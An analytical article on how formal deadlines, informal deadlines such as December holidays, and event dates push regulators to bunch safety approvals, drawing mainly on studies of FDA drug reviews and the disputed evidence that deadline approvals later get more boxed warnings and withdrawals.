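# How political and commercial calendars affect the timing of safety approvals

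## How a calendar can act on a safety decision

A safety approval is a decision that something is safe enough to sell, fly or release. Who makes that decision depends on the field. In the United States, a public regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a company may sell a new drug. At NASA, mission managers decide whether to launch. For most AI models, the company that built the model decides whether to release it and also earns money from the release.

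More checking would nearly always find a little more, so someone has to decide when to stop. That decision should ideally depend on what the checks have found so far and the consequences of waiting, but it often also depends on a date that may have nothing to do with the evidence.

Three kinds of dates can affect a safety decision. A formal deadline is one that a law or written agreement sets, with a penalty for missing it. The FDA, for instance, has ten months to rule on an ordinary drug application. An informal deadline is one that people work towards although no rule imposes it, as when an office tries to finish its pending work before the Christmas holidays. An event date is one chosen for political or commercial reasons, such as the evening a company has promised to show its new AI model on stage.

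Formal deadlines and event dates are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because both can press on people through embarrassment. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) defines a deadline as a target time plus a penalty for missing it, and the penalty need not be the one in the statute. On paper, the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in industry fees if it fell behind. But Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government who has studied the agency for years, explains in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that the main penalty for missing the date on any one drug is criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups.

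### Stopping or going on

Suppose a product looks safe, and a reviewer must choose between approving it today and checking it for another week. The extra week has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise do 500 units of harm, so it prevents an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 units of harm. Keeping a useful product from people for that week does 3 units of harm. Since 5 is more than 3, the reviewer checks for another week.

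Now suppose a deadline falls at the end of today and missing it costs the reviewer 4 units, in money or embarrassment. Continuing to check costs 3 + 4 = 7 and still brings in only 5, so the reviewer stops and approves, even though nothing about the product has changed. If the reviewer misses the deadline anyway, the 4 units are lost whatever happens next (a sunk cost), so the comparison returns to 5 against 3 and checking is worthwhile again.

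With the same numbers, a deadline should appear in the records as a spike in approvals on the last day before it, followed by a gap. The reviewer ordinarily approves a product once the chance of finding a flaw in the coming week drops below 0.6%, because 0.006 × 500 = 3. On the last day before the deadline, the threshold rises to 1.4%, because 0.014 × 500 = 7. The reviewer therefore approves every product between 0.6% and 1.4% that day instead of some weeks later. The gap follows because the remaining products are all above 1.4% and need much more checking that finds no flaws before they reach 0.6%.

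*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) models a regulator deciding when to approve a drug. Noisy evidence about the drug's quality arrives steadily, and an occasional bad reaction lowers the regulator's estimate of that quality. The regulator approves the drug when the estimate first exceeds a threshold. The uncertainty left after time *t* is 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²), where *s* is the variance of the initial estimate and σ² measures the noise in the evidence. With *s* = 1, σ² = 10 and time in weeks, the first ten weeks remove half of the original uncertainty and the next ten remove only a sixth. The threshold gradually falls because the regulator learns less from each additional week of waiting.

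A reward for approving before a deadline further lowers the bar for approval, which jumps back up as soon as the deadline passes. Carpenter and Grimmer prove that the regulator then approves nothing for some time. They also prove that a larger reward, or one offered for longer, never lowers the chance of a wrongful approval and may raise it.

It is hard to predict how much a deadline will raise the error rate. In simulations that Carpenter co-authored, the error rate hardly changed when the reward for meeting the deadline was small or very large, but it climbed steeply in a narrow range between. A legislature that tightened a deadline slightly and saw no harm would therefore have learned very little about the effect of tightening it further. Carpenter said in Harvard Magazine that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could quadruple the error, or worse.

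Because informal deadlines have no written penalty, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) models them as periods when a regulator loses more by waiting. The regulator gains *R* for each approval, loses *C* if an approved drug proves unsafe, and can wait one period, at a loss of *d*, to learn whether the drug is safe. If *p* is the chance that the drug is safe, approving at once is worth *R* − (1 − *p*)*C*, waiting is worth *pR* − *d*, and rejecting is worth nothing. The regulator therefore approves at once when *p* is above 1 − *d*/(*C* − *R*) and rejects at once when *p* is below *d*/*R*.

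If, for illustration, *R* is 10, *C* is 60 and the penalty for waiting is 1, the regulator immediately approves only drugs that are more than 98% likely to be safe. If the penalty rises to 5, the threshold falls to 90%. For drugs that are 95% likely to be safe, the regulator therefore waits in an ordinary month, when the penalty is 1, and catches the one in twenty that is dangerous. In the busy month, when the penalty is 5, it approves them all immediately, so the dangerous ones go on sale too.

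But the threshold for instant rejection also rises, from 10% to 50%, so a hurried regulator should reject more drugs without reviewing them properly. The arithmetic so far gives no reason to favour approval over rejection.

### Why the mistakes lean towards approval

A regulator can meet a deadline by refusing a drug as well as by approving it. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and carries much less risk to the FDA's reputation. It is hard to find out whether refusals also cluster before deadlines, because there are no consistent public data on drugs the FDA turned down. Research on timing is therefore almost entirely about approvals.

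Part of the explanation is that, as Cohen and colleagues observe, a refusal meets immediate resistance from the company and possibly from patients, while hardly anyone has a stake in opposing an approval. Commissioners and journalists also measure the agency's productivity by how many drugs it approves each year, but nobody can count the injuries that a rejected drug would have caused.

Deadlines can also influence a safety decision because a missed deadline is public the next day and can be blamed on a particular person, while harm takes years to emerge. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third were later withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new warning of the most severe kind or named in an official safety notice, and the first such event came a median of 4.2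 years after approval. For cancer drugs approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* gives a median of 2.2 years, though that count includes milder label changes.

Outright withdrawals are slower still. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of ten years between launch and first withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960. In 71% of all the withdrawals they studied, the supporting evidence was case reports, doctors' accounts of particular patients. It is hard to trace an injury to a drug from such reports, and nearly impossible to trace it to a week of review skipped a decade earlier.

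### The opposite pressure

Many critics of the FDA argue that its incentives favor delay. They say an official who approves a harmful drug faces congressional hearings and hostile editorials, and may never recover professionally, so officials decide defensively. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* makes this case most bluntly. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that wrongly withholding a product usually attracts no press. Another, published in 2015 by the free-market foundation FEE, points out that doctors and researchers keep watching a drug after approval, so a bad approval tends to come to light, whereas a good drug that the agency blocks mostly disappears.

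These arguments come from advocates, but slow review does cause deaths, and some of the harm can be quantified. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug. The threshold that minimized overall harm was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention. On these results, the FDA is neither too cautious nor too lax across the board.

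Officials can fear blame for both harm and delay. Critics can say that nobody notices an ordinary delay because there is no particular moment when it becomes news, but a deadline creates one. Officials plausibly worry mainly about being blamed for harm during most of a review, then for lateness in the last few weeks.

A rushed decision can be better for patients if the reviewer was too cautious to begin with. In the invented example, the reviewer counted a week's delay as a harm of 3. If the true harm to patients was 6, the penalty of 4 moved the decision in the right direction. Cohen and colleagues accept that hasty approvals might do good on balance for this reason. They reasonably add that an over-cautious agency should loosen its standards for every drug, not only for those that reach the front of the queue in the last days of a month.

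### Three questions for every case

Did decisions bunch before the date? Were the bunched decisions worse? Can one rule out selection, the possibility that cases near the date were riskier or harder from the start?

Bunching means more decisions just before a date, and fewer just after it, than would occur without the date. Raw counts exaggerate it because the pool of undecided cases shrinks over time. Researchers therefore use the approval hazard, which is the chance that a product not yet approved will be approved in a given month. Suppose a hypothetical group of 100 drugs has a ten-month deadline. In month nine the regulator approves 10 of the 100, a hazard of 10%. In month ten it approves 45 of the remaining 90, or 50%, and in month eleven 9 of the remaining 45, or 20%. The count of approvals falls to a fifth after the deadline, but the hazard falls only to two fifths. Measuring bunching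 also requires an estimate of the hazard in those months without a deadline, and the natural comparison is with the years before the rule existed.

A "worse" decision can mean that reviewers did not take proper care or that errors or harm followed, and Carpenter and colleagues distinguish the two. Studies of drugs mostly measure harm, as post-approval safety problems, and often report it as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it did not. If the regulator later withdraws 4 of 100 drugs from the deadline period and 1 of 100 others, the odds are 4/96 and 1/99. The odds ratio is about 4.1, close to the ratio of the withdrawal rates, which is 4. The difference is larger for common events. If an event happens in 60 of 100 cases in one group and 30 of 100 in another, the odds ratio is 3.5, although the event is only twice as likely.

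Even specialists can confuse odds with probability. Carpenter and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.27 for new severe warnings but describe it as a probability 3.27 times greater. If 10% of the other drugs had received such a warning, the probability would be about 2.7 times greater.

Selection is the hardest of the three to deal with. Difficult cases take longer and run close to the deadline, so late approvals might do more harm even if every reviewer worked flawlessly. Researchers can check whether the drugs bunched before the deadline were more novel or treated different diseases. They can compare them with drugs approved just after the deadline, which presumably were not easy cases either. Cohen and colleagues also calculated when each American drug was due by adding the standard review time to its application date. If companies were timing applications so that their riskiest drugs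 came due in a lax season, the drugs due in that season should prove less safe, whenever they were actually approved. These checks cannot rule out selection completely, because a reviewer's private unease about a drug appears in no dataset. Carpenter and colleagues concede that a study of past records cannot eliminate unmeasured causes.

A hazard rate can't be computed from a single rocket launch or AI release, so the evidence is documents and testimony, such as a record that a tester asked for another week and did not get it, or that somebody cut a check from the plan. These records can show more directly than any statistic that a date affected a decision. They are much weaker evidence of whether the date made the outcome worse, since a rushed release that goes well may have been lucky, and one that goes badly might have done so even after another month of tests.

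## Drug approvals and the FDA's review deadlines

In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to review a new drug, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby group. More than 70% of new medicines went on sale in another country first, and almost 60% had been available abroad for over a year before Americans could get them. Companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained about the wait.

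Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Drug companies would pay fees, the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers, and in return the agency would decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which treat conditions that have no satisfactory treatment or significantly improve on existing treatments. For standard drugs it was twelve months, which became ten after Congress renewed the law in 1997.

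The Congressional Research Service (2017) reports that the law is generally considered a success because the FDA hired more reviewers and cut its review times. Researchers still disagree about whether the drugs it approved close to the deadline were less safe than the others.

### What a late decision costs the FDA

The FDA pays no fine for a late decision, but its fee revenue is at stake every five years, when the user-fee law expires unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate new performance goals, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. An agency with a record of lateness would therefore have to bargain with the companies it had kept waiting. By 2008, company fees paid for about half of the $680 million a year that the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised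 Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The present law expires in September 2027, and the agency cannot collect fees after that without a new one, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page.

One late review does not endanger the FDA's user-fee funding, because the agency's goal is to finish 90% of reviews on time. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that once a drug has missed its deadline, finishing its review can no longer help the agency reach that year's goal, so staff have much less reason to hurry.

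The original deadlines ran from the day the company applied. Under the current agreement, the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the review period for an entirely new drug starts only after a 60-day check that the application is fit to review. A standard review therefore takes about a year from application and a priority review about eight months. If the company submits a major amendment during the review, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months. Any decision ends the review period, including a refusal that lists what the company must fix.

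### The spike moved when the deadline moved

Carpenter and colleagues looked for bunching in the FDA's approvals of 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008, 484 of them priority and 550 standard. For each month of a review, they compared the approval hazard under the deadlines with the hazard before the law. They controlled for the number of staff in the FDA's drug center, the year of the application and the company that submitted it. The table shows their hazard ratios by distance from the deadline.

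| Month of review | Priority drugs, 6-month deadline | Standard drugs, 12-month deadline (1993–1997) | Standard drugs, 10-month deadline (after 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the deadline month | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One month before | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Deadline month | 17.5 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| One month after | 11.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Two months after | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Three months after | 9.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
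| Four months after | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The law multiplied the hazard for priority drugs by 2.1 in the fourth month of review and by 17.5 in the sixth. Carpenter and colleagues describe this difference as an eightfold increase in the hazard between those months, but each ratio must compare one month of review with the same month before the law, because their figures for priority drugs before the law are exact reciprocals of their figures after it. The ratio for month six before the law, for example, is 0.057, which is 1 divided by 17.5.

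That is still a big difference, and it would not appear if approvals had clustered in month six to the same degree before 1992. But the ratios don't show how common month-six approvals were before the law. If the FDA hardly ever approved a priority drug in the sixth month of review then, a fairly modest number of approvals afterwards would give a very large ratio.

The standard drugs are better evidence, because their deadline changed. While the deadline was twelve months, the ratio was 0.4 in month ten and 11.7 in month twelve. After the deadline moved to ten months, the ratio rose to 7.8 in month ten and fell to 3.8 in month twelve. Both changes are unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004 and *p* = 0.02). If the spike came from the work itself, such as the time it takes to read a new drug's file, there would be no reason for it to move two months earlier when the deadline did.

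The drop in approvals after the deadline is less clear. For priority drugs, Carpenter and colleagues tested month six against months four and eight, when the approval hazard was low, but it was high in months seven and nine. Under the ten-month rule, the hazard halved in the month after the deadline, but that drop could easily be chance.

The three-month extension may explain some of this. In all three columns the ratio drops by the second month after the deadline and rises again in the third, when an extended deadline would fall. If the FDA was also bunching approvals before extended deadlines, bunching is more common than the paper concluded. That would also complicate the study of harm, because a drug rushed to meet an extended deadline would be counted as unrushed.

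The table also shows that under the ten-month rule, the FDA approved no standard drugs in months eight and nine. Presumably some reviews could have finished sooner, but the staff used all the time they had. A deadline can therefore create a spike in approvals by delaying easy ones as well as by rushing difficult ones.

### Counting the safety problems

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first test for harm, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time, counting safety withdrawals and new boxed warnings, the most severe kind of warning on an American drug label.

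Drugs approved near their review deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning (1.2 to 20.5). Both intervals are wide enough to be compatible with either a slight or a very large increase in risk.

The FDA immediately objected to the study. Its staff could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug center, called the difference between the two sets of data considerable. Criticizing the study, Throckmorton also said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which also implies that approvals cluster then.

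Throckmorton's remark is hard to reconcile with the study's data, in which only 88 of 314 drugs (28%) were approved in the two-month window. Part of the difference may come from drugs that the FDA first refused. When a company reapplies, the second review gets its own deadline, which a researcher counting months from the first application would miss. The FDA regards approval near a deadline as the norm.

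By July, Carpenter had corrected the figures. He admitted that his team had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too, and he released the raw data with a 151-page memo. According to KFF Health News, the original study found severe safety problems in 14% of the deadline drugs and 3% of the others, and the corrected figures were 15% of the 88 deadline drugs and 5% of the 226 others.

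The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the deadline group and 11 in the other. They give an odds ratio of about 3.4, down from about 5, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 8. The association remained, but four or five missing warnings had inflated it by about half. Because the result depends on only two dozen drugs, it is sensitive to disputes about individual labels.

### The larger study of 2012

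The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period and had a different purpose, to learn what happens to an agency's decisions when politicians control their timing. To study harm, they examined 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, again comparing the last two months before the deadline with all other times. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, whether it had priority status, how many drugs already existed for the same condition, how many drugs the company had previously brought through review, and the year of application.

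The odds ratio was 3.27 for new boxed warnings (95% interval about 1.2 to 8.7) and 6.92 for safety withdrawals (about 1.5 to 32), with both intervals calculated from the printed standard errors. The uncertainty was considerably smaller than in the 2008 study for warnings, but not for withdrawals. Deadline drugs also had more safety alerts (letters, press releases and advisories about a particular drug). Companies discontinued particular doses or forms of deadline drugs slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

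The paper describes the odds ratio for withdrawals as a ratio of probabilities, as it does the one for warnings, but here the error makes little difference because withdrawals are rare. If the withdrawal rate were 2% for the other drugs, an odds ratio of 6.92 would imply a rate of 12.4% for the deadline drugs, which is 6.2 times as high.

Selection could still bias the comparison, and Carpenter and colleagues took some steps to address this. They paired deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, using two different matching methods, and also compared them with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the law. The results varied a little by method, but deadline drugs did not do significantly better in any of these checks. New boxed warnings were more common among drugs that entered an already crowded field than among more novel drugs, even though the FDA should have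 known most about what to expect from drugs in crowded fields.

None of this accounts for doubts that reviewers had but did not record, because two drugs for the same disease from the same company can have very different files.

Using the FDA's database of suspected drug reactions, Carpenter and colleagues estimated that each safety withdrawal between 1996 and 2006 was associated with about 29,700 additional reports involving a death. These reports are not a count of people the drugs killed, because doctors and companies file them on suspicion, many reactions go unreported, and publicity about a dangerous drug probably prompts more reports. Carpenter and colleagues decline to link the figure to review deadlines.

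### What reviewers may have skipped

If deadlines do make approvals worse, reviewers are presumably cutting some part of their work short. Carpenter and colleagues suggest two parts that might be cut short, both of which come late in a review.

An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts that meets in public to discuss a difficult drug. In a sample of drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those under a deadline were significantly less likely to go before a committee than those without a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee than drugs approved at other points, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The first comparison is firmer but less relevant, because it does not single out the hurried approvals. It shows that the FDA consulted outside experts less after 1992, which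 could have happened for other reasons.

Deadlines may also affect the label, which tells doctors who should not take a drug and what to watch for. Staff usually settle its wording at the end of the review. In 2003 the inspector general of the health department surveyed FDA staff and reported concern that deadlines led them to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues studied 26 committee meetings on new drugs in 2008 and found that members discussed the label at every meeting, and that the discussion was cursory at only two.

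The label explanation fits the evidence on boxed warnings quite well. The FDA sometimes adds a boxed warning because it has discovered a danger, but it can also add one to properly describe a danger it already knew about. In such cases, two more weeks of work on the wording might have put the warning on the original label. The explanation fits withdrawals less well because the drug itself was the problem, though a clear warning might have kept some of those drugs away from the patients they harmed.

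Some people who had pushed for faster approval came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who complained that the movement had helped put drugs with known toxicities on sale without rigorous evidence that they worked. The activist was talking about faster approval in general and did not mention deadlines.

### The FDA's researchers reply

FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They objected that it left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding their own variables, they found that the link between time constraints and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

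The complaint about errors is credible, since Carpenter had conceded some in 2008 and the FDA has the original records. The loss of statistical significance is weaker evidence than it seems, because with so few withdrawals and warnings to explain, adding variables to a regression tends to widen the interval around each estimate. An effect can therefore lose significance without getting smaller. The FDA's researchers were also defending their employer's record, and Carpenter was defending his own study.

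The FDA's second reply, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), used new data on 219 drugs from an internal FDA database. Companies had submitted all of them after the ten-month deadline took effect and launched them before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither the size of the clinical trials nor the timing of the approval within the review predicted either outcome.

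Two other factors did predict new boxed warnings. Drugs that already carried a boxed warning at approval were reported to be 3.88 times more likely to get another, and priority drugs 3.51 times more likely to get one. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios too, and the FDA's researchers may have made the same mistake as Carpenter's team. *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017) quotes the researchers' explanation that for serious illnesses "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable".

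The 2012 study found a deadline effect even after adjusting for priority status. Without that adjustment, the deadline could appear to cause risk that actually came from priority drugs, if those drugs are riskier and also more likely to be approved right at the deadline.

A study of 219 drugs is also too small to rule out a sizable effect. If a quarter of them were deadline approvals and new boxed warnings were equally common in both groups, the 95% interval for the odds ratio would still run from about 0.4 to 2.4. The interval for withdrawals would run from about 0.25 to 4. Both ranges overlap with those from the 2012 study, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

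Schick, Miller and colleagues showed that a few easily counted features of an application, such as the number of patients in its trials, do not predict these safety problems. They conclude that the problems are not discernible during a review and so might not be avoidable with the data reviewers currently have. That conclusion goes too far, because a reviewer with another month would read case histories, question the company, or argue over the label, and we cannot learn from a regression on trial size what they would find.

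### A study from outside the dispute

The most useful later evidence comes from a study of 222 drugs by Downing and colleagues. They tested approval near a deadline as just one of several features, along with the type of drug, the disease it treated, the approval route and the length of the review.

The FDA approved about 24% of the drugs near its review deadline, according to Healio (2017), a medical news service. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, there were 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 official safety communications. These 123 events are several times as many as in the earlier studies, which allows a much tighter estimate. After adjusting for the other features, Downing and colleagues found that near-deadline drugs had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05).

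They also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, which makes it hard to blame speed itself. The fastest reviews were probably of drugs whose files raised few questions. This fits the idea that safety problems arise when reviewers run out of time while they still have doubts. It fits a selection effect equally well, since drugs that raise few questions would be both quicker to review and safer.

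Downing and colleagues counted safety communications, which can be much less serious than withdrawals. This may be why they found an effect and the FDA's researchers did not, although the two samples cover many of the same years. The FDA's researchers excluded safety communications and also biologics, drugs made from living cells, which had nearly twice the rate of safety events of other drugs in Downing's data. The disease a drug treated mattered more than the deadline. Psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times the comparison group's rate of safety events.

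The bunching of approvals around the FDA's review deadlines is well established. It appears under two versions of the deadline, and a senior FDA official acknowledged it unprompted while criticizing the study. The harm is still in dispute. An increase in later warnings and alerts of somewhat less than double seems a reasonable guess, since the estimate based on the most events is 1.9 and the FDA's own analyses gave lower estimates. There is too little evidence on withdrawals to support any number. It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the extra warnings, because selection is a problem in all of these studies. Studying a date such as the end of December avoids some of this difficulty, because it falls at a different stage of each review.

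Even if the deadlines did cause the extra warnings, the law may still have done more good than harm, as Carpenter and colleagues accept. Before the law, a typical review took more than two years, and some patients could not wait that long. The studies of later warnings do not measure what those patients gained from faster reviews.

### The same deadlines with fewer reviewers

The 1992 agreement sped up reviews by funding more FDA staff. In 2025 the agency lost many of those staff through layoffs and offers of early retirement, and it has not replaced them. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, November 2026) reported that the agency was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions and that companies were finding it harder to deal with. Some employees feared that a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs, according to *This Week at FDA*, a RAPS newsletter for regulatory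 specialists.

The agency also lacks a permanent head. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in 2026, and President Trump's nominee to succeed him, Heidi Overton, was still awaiting confirmation in mid-November. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time at the start of December. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts now expect no full-time commissioner for the rest of Trump's term.

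Carpenter and Grimmer's model gives a rough idea of how a staff shortage affects a review when the deadline doesn't change. In the earlier example, ten weeks of review removed half of the original uncertainty about a drug. If a depleted team learns half as much each week, which amounts to doubling σ² from 10 to 20, the same ten weeks remove only a third. The reviewers must then miss the deadline, refuse the drug, or approve it with more uncertainty remaining.

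Some reviews have run late. In June 2025 KalVista Pharmaceuticals announced that the FDA would miss its deadline for deciding on the company's treatment for hereditary angioedema, a rare swelling disorder, and that the agency had cited a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the drug a few weeks later. The delay was an annoyance for the company, but of the three outcomes, a late decision best protects the quality of the review. A well-known staff shortage may even make it easier for the agency to miss a deadline, because investors and patients already believe the explanation.

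The other two outcomes are much harder to detect. Companies do not always publish the reasons for a refusal. It takes years to see that an approval was weak, and the drugs the FDA approved in 2025 and 2026 will not have much of a safety record until about 2030. Meanwhile, the agency has set much shorter review targets, of one to two months, for drugs whose makers hold a new kind of priority voucher.

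The FDA's proposed user-fee agreement for 2028 to 2032, published in August 2026, would ease the ordinary deadlines slightly. It keeps the current review times, according to MichBio's *PDUFA VIII*, a summary from a Michigan industry group. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes one addition, a discretionary one-time extension of a drug's deadline. Reviewers with a specific doubt could then get more time without the review counting as late. But the extension would still end on a fixed date, and if the bumps in approvals three months after the old deadlines do come from extensions, approvals will probably bunch around that date as well.

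## Drug approvals in December, at month's end and before holidays

No law requires drug regulators to finish anything by December 31, so if approvals cluster before that date, the cause is probably how people organize their work.

Cohen and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 3,312 applications that the FDA approved between January 1980 and September 2016. They added 4,871 approvals granted in Japan, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU between 1980 and June 2014.

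December accounted for 15.07% of the American approvals and 21.06% of the foreign ones. The other months averaged 7.7% in the United States and 7.2% abroad, so the FDA approved nearly twice as many drugs in December as in an average other month (95% more), and the foreign regulators approved about three times as many. The paper and a summary by its publisher, the American Economic Association, give the American excess as "7.35%", but that figure is the gap in percentage points.

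Approvals also rose toward the end of the month. The FDA approved 45.5% more drugs from the 21st onwards than in either of the earlier ten-day periods, and foreign regulators approved 50.5% more. The last period averages slightly more than ten days, but that explains only about four percentage points of the difference.

The FDA approved about 1.6 drugs in an ordinary week outside December, and about 0.8 more than that in the week before Thanksgiving. Foreign regulators approved slightly fewer than usual that week. Before Lunar New Year, approvals rose in the Asian countries and fell in the United States and Europe. The Asian rise is significant only at the 10% level, perhaps partly because the Asian sample includes Japan, which has celebrated the New Year on January 1 since 1873.

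### Clearing desks before a break

Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators finish pending work before a break to start afresh afterwards. The rise in approvals before holidays is the best evidence for this. If the cause were global, such as the drug companies' own plans, approvals should rise in the same weeks everywhere.

Legal targets don't explain the pattern well. They count days from the application and differ between countries (about 300 days for a standard drug in the United States, 210 in the EU and 360 in Japan). The FDA's fiscal year ends in September, so officials who wanted better annual figures to show Congress would hurry then. Cohen and colleagues found no regulator with a quota for the calendar year, but they did find that regulators approved an especially large number of drugs in December when they had approved few earlier in the year.

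The calendar year does bring some public pressure, however. The FDA's drug center counts the entirely new drugs it approves from January to December, as in *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*, and in December 2018 Scott Gottlieb, then commissioner, publicly celebrated a record total. Staff who hurry in December may be thinking of that total as well as the holidays. That would make the year's end a more public deadline than "clearing desks" suggests, though still an informal one.

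Part of the foreign peak comes from Japan's approval schedule. Japan generally approves new drugs only in March, June, September and December, according to *Regulatory Systems in Japan*, a guide from the contract research firm CMIC Group. If those four batches were equal, a quarter of Japanese approvals would come in December even without a rush. Japan may also hurry more in March, at the end of its fiscal year. Lee (2022), in *Japan rolls out higher than average 32 approvals in March*, reported only nine approvals for the previous December.

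Cohen and colleagues also dated each foreign approval by when a commercial database first listed the drug as registered or launched. Some of their dates may therefore reflect when a company chose to start selling the drug rather than when the regulator approved it. Because they pool the foreign countries, it is hard to tell how much of the peak comes from these launch dates and how much from Japan's schedule.

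Companies in the United States also rush to file at year-end. *Long Hot Summer For Novel Drug Reviews Forecast At US FDA*, from the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, describes a surge of applications every December. The 2019 surge left the FDA with decisions due on 16 novel drugs in August 2020 alone. Since late 2012, the FDA has carried out a 60-day check before reviewing entirely new drugs, so a decision on a drug submitted in December is due the following August if it has priority review and the following December if it has standard review. August, November and December were the three busiest months for novel approvals between 2014 and 2023, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Novel Approvals Peak Near Year-End, Analysis Of Last Decade Suggests*.

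Formal deadlines may therefore explain much of the recent December peak. The older peak is harder to explain this way, because from the late 1990s to 2012 a decision on a standard application that arrived in December was due the following October, and before 1992 there were no such deadlines.

### A smaller peak than before

The FDA responded to an early draft of the study by saying that the problem had mostly gone away. An agency spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that December accounted for almost 40% of approvals from the 1980s until 1992, but only about 12% of approvals for entirely new drugs by 2020 (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, 2020).

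The 40% figure can hardly apply to all approvals. The American sample contains only about 500 December approvals, and if the number of approvals was steady from year to year, 40% of those before 1992 would account for nearly all of them. The spokesperson was probably talking about entirely new drugs in both periods.

If so, the 1992 law may have weakened the informal year-end deadline by giving each drug its own formal due date, with those dates scattered across the year. Before the law, the end of the year was one of the few dates an FDA reviewer had to work towards.

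In 2025 the FDA approved 46 entirely new drugs, seven of them (15%) in December. If approvals were spread evenly over the year, December would have about four, and chance alone would produce seven or more in roughly one year in twelve. The FDA's fuller list, *New Drug Application (NDA) Approvals*, also includes new versions of existing drugs, so it is closer to what Cohen and colleagues studied. Of the 127 approvals on that list, 13 (10%) came in December, one fewer than in August.

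The month-end rush seems to have lasted better. On the same list, 54 approvals came on the 21st or later, 48% more than the average for the two earlier parts of the month. That nearly matches the historical effect, but one year is a small sample and the difference is only borderline significant.

### More reports of harm

To measure harm, Cohen and colleagues counted reports of suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2016, and similar reports in the EU's database. When an American report listed several drugs, they counted it only against the main suspected drug. They compared drugs approved in December with drugs for the same disease approved that year.

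Drugs approved in December had about 23% more reports in the United States and 18% more in the EU. The authors round both figures to 20%. The 95% interval for the American figure runs from roughly zero to 51%, so the result is significant at the 10% level but not quite at the usual 5%. The European estimate looks more convincing, with an interval of 6% to 32%.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow, however, because the analysis includes some drugs more than once. A drug that treats several diseases enters once for each disease, and in Europe once for each disease in each country, even though a typical European record gives one total of reports for the whole region. A drug for two diseases that Germany and Spain both approved could therefore appear four times, apparently with the same number of reports each time. The standard errors allow for similarities among drugs for the same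 disease, but not for repeats of one drug across diseases. The American results have the same problem to a lesser degree.

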